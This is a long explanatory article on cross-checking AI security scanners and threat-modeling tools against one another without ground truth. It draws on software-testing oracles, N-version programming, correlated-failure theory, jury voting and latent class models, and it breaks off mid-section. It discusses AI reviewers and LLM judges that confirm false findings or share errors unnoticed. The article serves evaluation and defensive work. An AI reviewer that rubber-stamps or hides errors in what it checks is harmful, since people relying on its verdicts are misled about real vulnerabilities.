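# Cross-checking AI security tools against each other when the right answer is unknown

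## What AI security tools produce and why it is hard to check

Cross-checking AI security tools means using one tool's output to judge another's, whether by comparing the two outputs, having one tool review the other's output, or taking a vote among several tools. Security teams do this because they now use AI models for work where nobody knows the answers in advance. A team that runs a model over its source code may get back forty claimed weaknesses, with no existing list to check them against. If a second model from another vendor then reports thirty, some of which match the first model's, the team has to decide how much to infer from where the models agree and disagree.

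### Threat models, findings and severity ratings

Teams cross-check three kinds of output, and an invented photo-sharing website can illustrate all three. Users log in, upload photos and sort them into albums. An album stays private unless its owner creates a link and sends it to someone. The server saves each photo under the file name that came with the upload, then uses an image library to make a small preview.

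A threat model describes what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what would prevent it. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Adam Shostack (2024) breaks the work into four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did "a good job". To answer the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying something one did), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. An entry for the photo service might describe a friend forwarding an album link, which lets a stranger who receives it see the private photos for as long as the link works, and propose expiring links to limit the damage. This threat is information disclosure. Other threats fit several types, so *Threat Modelling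 using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) lets a threat have more than one STRIDE label. Two analysts can therefore label the same threat differently without either being wrong.

A finding is one claimed threat or vulnerability that a tool reports, before anyone has confirmed it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the help page for a product that scans code with the company's Claude models, each finding includes the file and lines concerned, the evidence, how an attacker would reach the flaw, and advice on fixing it. For the photo service, a tool might report a path traversal flaw, in which the upload program does not check file names. A logged-in user could name a photo `../../settings` and overwrite the service's own files outside the photo folder, since each `../` moves up one folder. A second finding might be a missing access check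 that lets anyone who requests photo number 123 see it.

The severity rating measures how bad a finding is. Anthropic uses four levels. Critical means that anyone can exploit the flaw over the network to read and change data, without a login, action by a victim or special conditions. High covers serious flaws that fall short of this, for instance because the attacker needs a login. The file-name flaw is High because the attacker needs an account. A sceptical colleague would dispute that rating, because anyone can open an account on the photo service in a minute.

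A single product can now deliver all of this. Two that do are Anthropic's Claude Security and Codex Security, which OpenAI describes in *Codex Security now in research preview* (March 2026). Codex Security first builds a threat model of the project, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a long, plain-language account of how a program works and where it may be vulnerable, including where users upload data. It then uses the threat model as context to find and rank vulnerabilities. Claude Security also uses the threat model to decide what to flag and how to rate it. Both companies let customers edit the threat model. This matters because, if the photo service's threat model leaves out the image library, the scan may give that library little attention, and any flaw in it will be rated using an inaccurate description of the system.

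### How far a right answer exists

Ground truth is the correct answer against which one could score a tool's output, such as the full list of real vulnerabilities in a program. A tool can err by reporting a problem that isn't real (a false positive) or by failing to report a real one (a miss). *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, applies the same distinction to threat models, counting incorrect threats against the correctness of an analysis and overlooked threats against its completeness.

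False alarms are easier to count than misses. The team has F and can check each finding in it. This work is called triage, and it involves deciding which findings are real and which need action first. It takes up people's time, and the open-source maintainers who spoke to OpenAI complained less about a shortage of vulnerability reports than about too many poor ones. Still, the team can finish triage, while counting misses would require R, which nobody has.

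An experiment can often show whether a single claimed flaw in code is real. To check the path traversal, an engineer sets up a copy of the photo service, uploads a picture with the doctored name and looks for a new file outside the photo folder. A test that shows, on a working system, that a claimed vulnerability has the claimed effect is called a proof of concept. A failed attempt does not rule the flaw out, because the engineer may have configured the copy wrongly or missed the one input that works. Codex Security automates this step. OpenAI defines validation as trying to reproduce a potential vulnerability in an isolated environment before showing it to the user, but promises to do so only "where possible". SiliconANGLE reported that the product keeps logs of the flaws that did not pass, which developers can search later.

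Even when a run succeeds, someone has to know what should have happened to judge the result. A crash needs little interpretation, but the missing access check doesn't cause one. The server returns a photo as usual, and only someone who knows the album was private can tell that the response is a flaw.

Design threats depend much more on this kind of knowledge. An engineer can confirm in seconds that a stranger can open a forwarded album link, but running the software won't show whether that is a threat or simply how sharing works. That depends on what the service promised its users. Other threats can't be tested for practical reasons. They might involve an employee with database access who copies private photos, or a feature that nobody has built yet. When researchers score models on threats, the "ground truth" may therefore be an expert judgement. Pourhanifeh and colleagues, for example,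 took six threats to 5G mobile networks and their STRIDE labels from an earlier study. A model's answer that differs from such labels may be a mistake, or it may be a valid category that the earlier experts did not list.

Severity is partly a matter of fact and partly of judgement. The code determines whether an attacker needs a login, but raters have to judge how much that requirement should lower the severity when logins are freely available. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of vulnerabilities that Claude has found in open-source software can show three severities for one finding, from Claude, an outside security firm and the project's maintainer. Its glossary defines severity as "the assessor's rating of impact", which leaves no independent rating to show which of the three is right. The ambiguity predates AI. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020), which draws on 20 projects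 that a specialist firm carried out by hand, lists assigning risk and ranking threats among the typical problems.

Completeness is the hardest property to check. The same dashboard reports a "true positive rate", the share of findings reviewed by outside firms that turned out to be real (including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers chose not to fix). It reports no rate for missed bugs, and it is hard to see how it could. In the projects that Yskout and colleagues describe, the people who built the system joined a working session, an expert then analysed the system alone, and a colleague checked the quality of the result, partly because session participants tended to overlook parts of the system. Even so, Yskout and colleagues list a validated measure of threat model quality as a problem for future research. Shostack suggests checking whether, over the longer run, penetration tests (attacks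 that a company commissions on itself), bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. These are reasonable signs, but they arrive months after the team has had to act on the threat model.

When the right answer is unknown, a team can read the tool's output closely instead, but this works only for some readers. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack argues that judging an AI-written threat model takes some skill in threat modeling, and that the text's confident tone and tedious length make it harder to judge. Teams without that skill, which have the most reason to use the tool, are therefore the least able to tell when it is wrong.

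### The oracle problem in software testing

Software testers faced this difficulty long before AI models wrote security reports. A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which testers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. A written specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle. A crash is an "implicit" oracle, since it is wrong in almost any program. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. The survey treats ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, useful for definitions but unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

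In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called the hardest cases "non-testable programs", meaning programs that people write to find an answer they do not have. A vulnerability scanner fits this description fairly well.

The year before, Davis and Weyuker had proposed a way around the problem, which they called a pseudo-oracle. This is a second program for the same task, which a different team writes independently, perhaps in a different programming language. The tester runs both on the same input x and accepts the result if f₁(x) = f₂(x). Engineers of fault-tolerant systems do something similar while the system is running, called N-version programming, in which k versions run side by side and vote when their outputs differ. Barr and colleagues combine the two into one rule with a threshold t, accepting the most common output if at least t of the k versions produced it. Setting t =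 k requires all versions to agree, which for two versions is the original pseudo-oracle. When k is odd, setting t to k/2 rounded up gives a majority vote.

The rule tests only for agreement. If both teams misread the same line of the requirements, both programs return the same wrong number and the check passes. The method therefore depends heavily on independence. It is less useful when errors are correlated, meaning that two tools make mistakes together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

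Security findings are usually harder to compare than numbers because two tools can describe the same flaw differently. One may report an "unchecked file name" in the photo service and another an "arbitrary file write", and someone has to work out that these are the same flaw. Duplicates are easy to miss even within one programme. In its update of November 2, 2026, Anthropic lowered three of the totals on its dashboard, including the number of findings it had reported to maintainers, after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. It also dropped some findings that it had withdrawn.

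Once the team has matched the findings, it can compute the overlap, also called the Jaccard index, by dividing the number of findings both tools share by the number of distinct findings from either. Say one tool reports eight findings on the photo service and another reports six, with four in common. That makes ten distinct findings and an overlap of 4/10, or 0.4. If the person doing the matching decides that one more pair describes the same flaw, the overlap rises to 5/9, about 0.56, even though neither tool's output has changed. Repeated runs of the same tool may not overlap perfectly either. Two scans of the same code by Claude Security can return different results because, according to Anthropic, the analysis is designed to adapt on each run. Some of the difference between two vendors' tools may just be this kind of variation between runs.

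### Comparison, review and vote

People use the word cross-checking for procedures that differ in what the second model receives, and this largely decides which errors they can catch.

Comparing independent outputs is the method closest to the pseudo-oracle. Two tools work on the same code or design without receiving each other's results, and the team then compares their lists, mainly to catch misses. If only the second tool reports a missing access check, either the first tool missed a real problem or the second produced a false positive, and the team knows which item to investigate. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, recommends something similar for a related task, matching the safeguards in one security standard to those in another, where the output has "no ground truth to validate against". Her second opinion comes from a chain of published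 cross-references instead of another model. She also warns that the analysts' agreement may be groupthink if they all side with the model but the published mappings differ.

In second-model review, a second model receives the first model's output with an instruction to confirm or refute it. The aim is to catch false positives and inflated severity ratings. For example, a reviewer that traces the uploaded file name through the photo service's code might find that an earlier step removes the dots and slashes, which would refute the path traversal finding. Anthropic's *Claude Security* product page describes such a step, in which Claude re-examines each result to prove or disprove it and then assigns severity and confidence. Because one vendor supplies both the first model and the reviewer, this step offers less independence than a review by another company's model might.

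A reviewer that receives only the first list will have trouble noticing what is missing from it, because it can correctly judge whether each listed item is real without ever considering an unlisted one. Suppose the first model's threat model covers logins, albums and links but omits the image library, which has to decode files from strangers and might let an attacker in through a malformed one. Every entry is sound, so the reviewer approves them all, and nothing in the list points to the library. To find it, the reviewer would have to go back to the code or the design and repeat the first model's work, and by then reading the list has already influenced its idea of what a threat to this service looks like. Telling the reviewer to look for missing items probably helps a little, provided it also has the code.

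A panel vote puts one question to several models and takes the answer that enough of them give. It is meant to catch errors that only one model makes. It suits questions with few possible answers, such as whether a finding is real or whether it should be rated High or Medium. The team has to choose how many models must agree. Accepting whatever any one of three models reports minimizes misses but lets in the most false positives, and requiring all three to agree does the reverse. Majority voting works poorly for open-ended lists. If only one of three models reports the image library, the vote discards the finding, whereas a plain comparison of the three lists would have shown it to someone.

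## What agreement between two tools proves

When a second tool confirms a finding, the finding becomes more likely to be real. How much more likely depends on how often that tool confirms real findings and how often it confirms false ones. Suppose a model reports 100 findings on the photo service, 20 of them real, and a second model reviews the list. The second model confirms 80% of the 20 real findings and 20% of the 80 false ones, which is 16 of each. A confirmed finding therefore has a 50% chance of being real, up from 20% before the review.

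Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result as a multiplication of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(confirmed | real) / P(confirmed | false)

P(confirmed | real) is the chance that a finding is confirmed if it is real. The odds that a finding is real start at 20 to 80, or 1/4. The confirmation multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance. This result depends heavily on how many findings are real to begin with. If only 5 of the 100 were real, the same reviewer's confirmation would raise the chance to just 17%.

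The calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the first model's, so that it accepts only 20% of the claims that the first model got wrong. Suppose instead that both models make the same mistake, such as treating every uploaded file name as dangerous even where an earlier step has cleaned it. The reviewer might then confirm, say, 60% of the false findings. That makes 16 real findings and 48 false ones, so a confirmed finding has only a 25% chance of being real, up from 20% before the review. Testing the reviewer on known real flaws would not reveal the problem, because it still confirms 80% of those.

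A team without ground truth can't tell from the number of confirmations whether the first model is very good or the two models make the same mistakes. The reviewer that shares the first model's errors confirms 64 of 100 findings, but an independent reviewer would also confirm 64 if about 73 of the findings were real.

### What two tools miss together

Suppose two tools work separately on the same system and each misses 30% of the real threats. If their misses are independent, both miss a given threat with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the misses are correlated, the joint figure is higher:

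P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1−p)

Here p is each tool's miss rate, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both tools miss exactly the same threats. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, so 19.5% of the threats get past both tools, more than twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

With the same numbers, the second tool finds 70% of the threats the first one missed if the two tools' misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, it finds only 35% of them, even though its overall miss rate hasn't changed.

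Correlated misses also increase the overlap between two tools' findings. Ignoring false positives, suppose there are 100 real threats. Two independent tools both find 49 of them and together find 91, an overlap of 49/91, or 0.54. Two correlated tools both find 59.5 on average and together find 80.5, an overlap of 0.74. A team that reads high overlap as a sign of completeness would trust the correlated pair more, although it misses 19.5 threats on average and the independent pair misses 9.

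### Why separately built tools fail on the same cases

Two tools can make correlated errors even if their makers have no contact. The standard explanation comes from research on N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, traced the correlation to some inputs being harder than others.

Their model starts with all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later authors call this the difficulty of x. Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², exactly as independence would suggest. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square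 of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The chance that both tools fail on the same input is the squared mean failure rate plus the variance in failure rate across inputs. Multiplying the two tools' failure rates leaves out the variance, so it underestimates how often both fail unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

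Suppose the inputs are 100 threats to the photo service. Seventy-five are easy, like the forwarded album link, and a typical tool misses 10% of them. The other 25 are hard, like the malformed picture that attacks the image library, and a typical tool misses 90% of them. Each tool then misses 30% overall, as before. On average, two tools both miss 0.75 of the easy threats and 20.25 of the hard ones, for a total of 21. The formula gives the same rate, since the squared mean of 0.09 plus the variance of 0.12 is 0.21. Almost all the threats that both tools miss are hard ones, and a third tool of the same kind would probably miss most of them too.

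Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the mechanism with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions they share are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too, even though the pumps don't affect each other.

The effect can be very large when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input about 0.003% of the time. In the example, both fail 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often, because nearly all the failures fall on two difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee make the related point that a low rate of joint errors does not show independence. Two excellent tools may rarely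 be wrong together and still be wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

These results describe the average pair of programs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. This could be true of a security team's two tools, but the team would need ground truth to find out. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) could measure shared errors because they had an answer key for their test questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

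### Tools that differ on purpose

In the Eckhardt–Lee model both programs come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that people develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

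P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the threats that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and it makes joint misses rarer than they would be if the methods missed threats independently. Suppose method A misses 10% of one half of the threats and 50% of the other half, and method B does the reverse. Each misses 30% overall, but both miss the same threat in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of cases. Independent misses would coincide in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of cases, so the covariance is 0.05 − 0.09, or −0.04.

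For the photo service, a plausible pair would be a fuzzer, which feeds software malformed inputs until something breaks, and a language model that reads the code. The fuzzer might expose a flaw the model missed by crashing the image library with a damaged picture. It would do badly at finding the missing access check, which causes no crash, but the model would have a fair chance of detecting it. A second language model with the same instructions would probably find and miss much the same flaws as the first.

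A different name, vendor or even technology does not by itself make the covariance negative, since both tools may still struggle with the same long, tangled stretch of code. The theorem describes what a team should look for in a second tool, but the team needs a test with known answers to find out whether a tool has it. Choosing the best combination is also harder for votes than for simple comparisons. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to spread methods across versions for certain systems that need only one correct version, but no simple rule for systems that need two correct versions out of three.

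Diversity may also shrink over time. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, study how debugging makes each version of the software more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to two security tools if both vendors improve them against the same public list of old vulnerabilities.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

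*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether independently written programs fail independently. The case for N-version programming depended on the assumption that they do. Two earlier experiments could not have contradicted this assumption, because the researchers had counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed.

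Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, producing 241 yes-or-no results per input. Virginia students wrote nine programs and Irvine students wrote 18. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that a common set would not filter out a shared fault. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. As ground truth, they used the output of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had put through several million tests.

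Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, these rates would have made two or more programs fail on the same input about 127 times in the million, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too, although their authors had worked on opposite sides of the country.

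The shared faults were mostly subtle. For example, a programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. The faults that Knight and Leveson describe as uncorrelated were more ordinary slips, such as using the wrong index to look up a value. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest this may be because compilers and testing remove random slips but leave common misconceptions.

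Advocates of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the experiment was first published. The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27%, though they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard. The critics also thought that the six-page specification left little room for diversity, and pointed to a UCLA flight control experiment with a 64-page specification. According to Knight and Leveson, the extra pages prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs more alike.

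Knight and Leveson's strongest reply was that the UCLA group, Avizienis and his colleagues, had reported that identical faults were rare, but two different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had seen this happen with faults in unrelated parts of the code. The published UCLA results contained no test of whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led group under David Eckhardt did test this on 20 programs from four universities, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. By Knight and Leveson's account, that group also rejected independence, and one of its members was John Kelly, who had been among the critics.

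Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, raised another objection, which applies more strongly to security teams than it did to aircraft. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions produce similar errors, so failures that look different should not count against it. Knight and Leveson answered that a flight computer that produces no answer has also failed. A security team, however, can stop and investigate. If one model wrongly rates the path traversal Low and another wrongly rates it Critical, the conflict at least draws attention to the finding. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so there is no conflict to notice.

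Knight and Leveson drew a narrow conclusion because they had tested only one small program and did not know whether the result would hold for others. Redundancy still helped in their experiment. Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs into voting groups of three, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable any particular group will be.

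Interest in N-version programming had faded outside safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models have made code cheap. The older warning in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* still applies. They argue that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

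### Adding more voters

The mathematical case for a panel vote is older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority. Let n be an odd number of voters, each of whom is right with probability r, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

P(n) = the sum, for k from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n,k) × r^k × (1−r)^(n−k)

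where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose which k voters are right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if r is above one half (and below 1), P(n) rises with every pair of added voters and approaches 1. If r is below one half, P(n) falls towards 0. With r = 0.7, three voters reach 78.4% and eleven reach 92.2%.

Models that struggle with the same questions do not get this benefit. The table compares three panels of models that decide whether findings are real. Each model is right 70% of the time on average, and the panels differ only in how difficulty is spread across the findings. In the "hard quarter" panel, models are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the findings and 10% of the time on the rest. In the "misleading half" panel, they are always right on half of the findings and right 40% of the time on the other half.

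| Models voting | Independent errors | Hard quarter | Misleading half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% | 65.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 75.0% | 62.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% | 50% |

As the panel grows, the vote converges on the answer most models would give to each question. In the hard quarter panel, most models are wrong on 25% of the findings, so the vote's accuracy can't exceed 75%, and three models are enough to get most of the possible gain. In the misleading half panel, adding models makes the vote less accurate, because a single model sometimes gets a misleading finding right by luck, but the majority of a large panel almost never does.

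Eckhardt and Lee found the same patterns for software. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they tried several invented distributions. In one, a system needed 17 versions to reach a reliability that would have taken only five if the versions failed independently. In another, seven versions did better than any larger number. They also constructed a case like the misleading half, in which 60% of programs fail on certain inputs, but called it "perhaps highly unlikely". That seems right for well-tested flight software, but it is less clear for security findings, where a confident, plausible report may well mislead more than half of the models that read it.

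Unanimous agreement has the same problem. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes ten AI reviewers that all endorsed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single test then showed that the vulnerability did not exist. If ten reviewers each erred 30% of the time independently, all ten would be wrong about six times in a million. But on a question that nine in ten models get wrong, all ten would be wrong about 35% of the time.

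### What a disagreement proves

Agreement between two tools only changes how likely their answer is to be right, but a contradiction proves that at least one of them is wrong. If one tool reports that a logged-in user can overwrite files through the photo upload and the other reports that they can't, exactly one is wrong. If one rates the flaw High and the other rates it Critical, at least one is wrong under any given standard, and both are wrong if the correct rating is Medium.

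This holds only if the tools' reports contradict each other on the same claim. Leaving the path traversal off a list doesn't contradict a report of it, since the tool may never have analyzed that part of the code. The tools may also make different assumptions, for example if one assumes that the upload program runs with the default settings and the other assumes the company's own. Knight and Leveson guarded against a similar mistake by giving all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers. In an earlier experiment with the same missile problem, programs had seemed to fail when they had only rounded numbers differently.

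A contradiction doesn't show which tool is wrong either. In the example at the start of this section, the independent reviewer rejects 68 of the 100 findings, and 4 of those are real. A team that sides with the reviewer on these will be right 94% of the time but will throw away a fifth of the real flaws. If half of the first model's findings had been real, a rejected finding would have a 20% chance of being real, rather than 6%. The team can't tell from a rejection which situation it is in, so it has to get the error rates from another source or check the finding directly.

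When two programs give different results, engineers sometimes choose a response that is safe whichever program is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. On the Airbus A310, if the two programs that controlled the slats and flaps kept giving different results, the system disconnected and the crew could land with backup procedures. The photo service could likewise switch off uploads until an engineer has tried the doctored file name. That is reasonable for one disputed finding, but with 68 of them uploads would be off almost all the time.

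## Estimating accuracy and missed problems from disagreement

A team that doesn't know its tools' error rates can try to estimate them from the outputs alone. Some statistical methods use how often several tools agree to estimate how accurate each one is. Others use the overlap between the tools' lists of problems to estimate how many problems none of them found. The basic versions of both assume that the tools make errors independently, and their estimates can be badly wrong when the tools don't.

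### Accuracy from agreement rates

Suppose three tools each judge whether the same few thousand findings are real. Assume that their errors are independent and also symmetric, meaning that a tool is as likely to reject a real finding as to accept a false one. Two tools agree when both are right or both are wrong, so tools with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree at the rate

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)

The algebra is easier with c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a tool that guesses and 1 for a tool that is always right. The equation then becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂. Three tools give three such equations, and solving them for tool 1 gives

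c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose tools 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the findings, tools 1 and 3 on 66%, and tools 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and tool 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for tool 2 and 70% for tool 3, without anyone checking the findings.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, because reversing every answer leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so the team has to assume that its tools mostly do better than guessing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies a related method to language models that judge other models' answers, resolves this ambiguity by using the majority vote.

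Now suppose tools 2 and 3 share more of their errors, so that both are wrong on 12% of the findings instead of 6%. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but they agree on 74% of the findings instead of 62%. Tool 1 agrees with each of them as often as before.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if tools 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
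| Tool 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Tool 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The formula gives tools 2 and 3 higher scores because they agree with each other, and gives tool 1 a lower score because it disagrees with them. A team that kept only the top scorer would discard its best tool and keep one that is wrong twice as often.

It doesn't take much correlation to do this. The errors of tools 2 and 3 have a correlation of about 0.33. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language-model judges on items with known labels and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of each pair. By a standard formula, k/(1 + (k−1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, those nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

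With three tools, the team couldn't tell from the data that its estimates were wrong, because three agreement rates are just enough to determine three accuracies. Four tools give six agreement rates for four accuracies, so a pair that agrees suspiciously often may cause a poor fit. But an error that all the tools share would still fit perfectly, however many tools of the same kind the team added. Suppose each tool responds to how plausible a finding sounds, and plausibility matches the truth 75% of the time. Tools that track plausibility with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy would agree at exactly the original rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, but they would be right about the flaws only 70%, 65% and 60% of the time.

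### Tools with unequal error rates

Real tools rarely have symmetric errors. A cautious reviewer may confirm nearly every real finding and many false ones too, so it needs two error rates instead of one. Let s be the share of real findings a tool confirms, g the share of false findings it confirms, and π the share of findings that are real. If errors are independent, two tools both confirm a finding with probability

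P(both confirm) = s₁s₂π + g₁g₂(1−π)

Two tools can produce four results on a finding (both confirm it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does). The shares of these results add up to 100%, so only three are independent, too few to determine five unknowns. In 1980 Hui and Walter, working on medical tests, solved this by using two populations, which gives six independent numbers and adds only one unknown, the second population's π. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions for this method. The disease must be more common in one population, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors must be independent among animals with the same true status.

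A security team could try this with a neglected codebase and a well-kept one, but the second condition, that each tool's error rates are the same in both, looks doubtful. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted known vulnerabilities in code files and found that models tend to stop after reporting a few. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 91% of the flaws in C files that had one each and 39% in files that had nine. Hui and Walter's method needs flaws to be more common in one codebase than in the other, but that difference would also change the tools' error rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead forms the two populations by splitting items according to a model's score. Findings with low scores may be harder to judge, though, in which case error rates would again differ between the populations.

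With three or more tools, one population is enough. Dawid and Skene published the usual method in 1979, and *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes how it works for software classifiers. The method starts with a guess about which findings are real, often the majority vote, and estimates each tool's error rates against that guess. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the tools that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Here too, the tools' errors must be independent. If two tools share errors, the guess shifts towards their answers, and the method then gives them more weight because they match it.

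The method has worked fairly well where researchers could check it. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested Hui and Walter's approach on two programs that predicted whether American adults earned over $50,000, with men and women as the two populations. The estimated range for the share of high earners included the true figure for men and missed it by 0.007 for women. The method came close on some of the other quantities but not all. The researchers had trained the two programs on different columns of the data, which probably made their errors less alike, an advantage that two language models trained on much the same public code don't have.

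*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study in medical statistics, found that when the independence assumption is wrong, the estimates become biased but are still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth. That advantage isn't guaranteed. In the three-tool example, treating tool 1 as the truth would score the others at 74% and 66%, which at least ranks them correctly, but the team would already have to know that tool 1 was the best. Some models allow for dependence, but according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the analyst then needs to know which tests are dependent, ideally from knowledge of how the tests work. Few buyers of AI security tools know enough about how the models were trained to tell which tools are dependent.

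### Language models as judges

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' work have the same difficulty. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, judged whether 2,143 reports from code-review agents had detected a known vulnerability. The two models agreed on 96.9% of the verdicts. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each would be right 98.4% of the time. The researchers checked 25 random agreements by hand and found no errors. They also checked 25 disagreements and sided with Opus in 21. They don't claim that these checks measure overall accuracy. If both judges were wrong on 5% of the verdicts they agreed on, a check of 25 would still find no errors 28% of the time.

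*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including those in which their errors are correlated, instead of solving for just one set. The conclusions are less precise but don't require assuming independence. Suppose a team requires each reviewer to be right at least 85% of the time. Two such reviewers can disagree on at most 30% of findings, since one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Tools 2 and 3 in the first example disagreed on 38%, so at least one falls short of the standard. Agreement doesn't show that reviewers meet the standard, because two reviewers who agree on everything may both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

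A few expert answers can settle much of this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers that experts have labelled with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. The basic correction is

π = (share confirmed − g) / (s − g)

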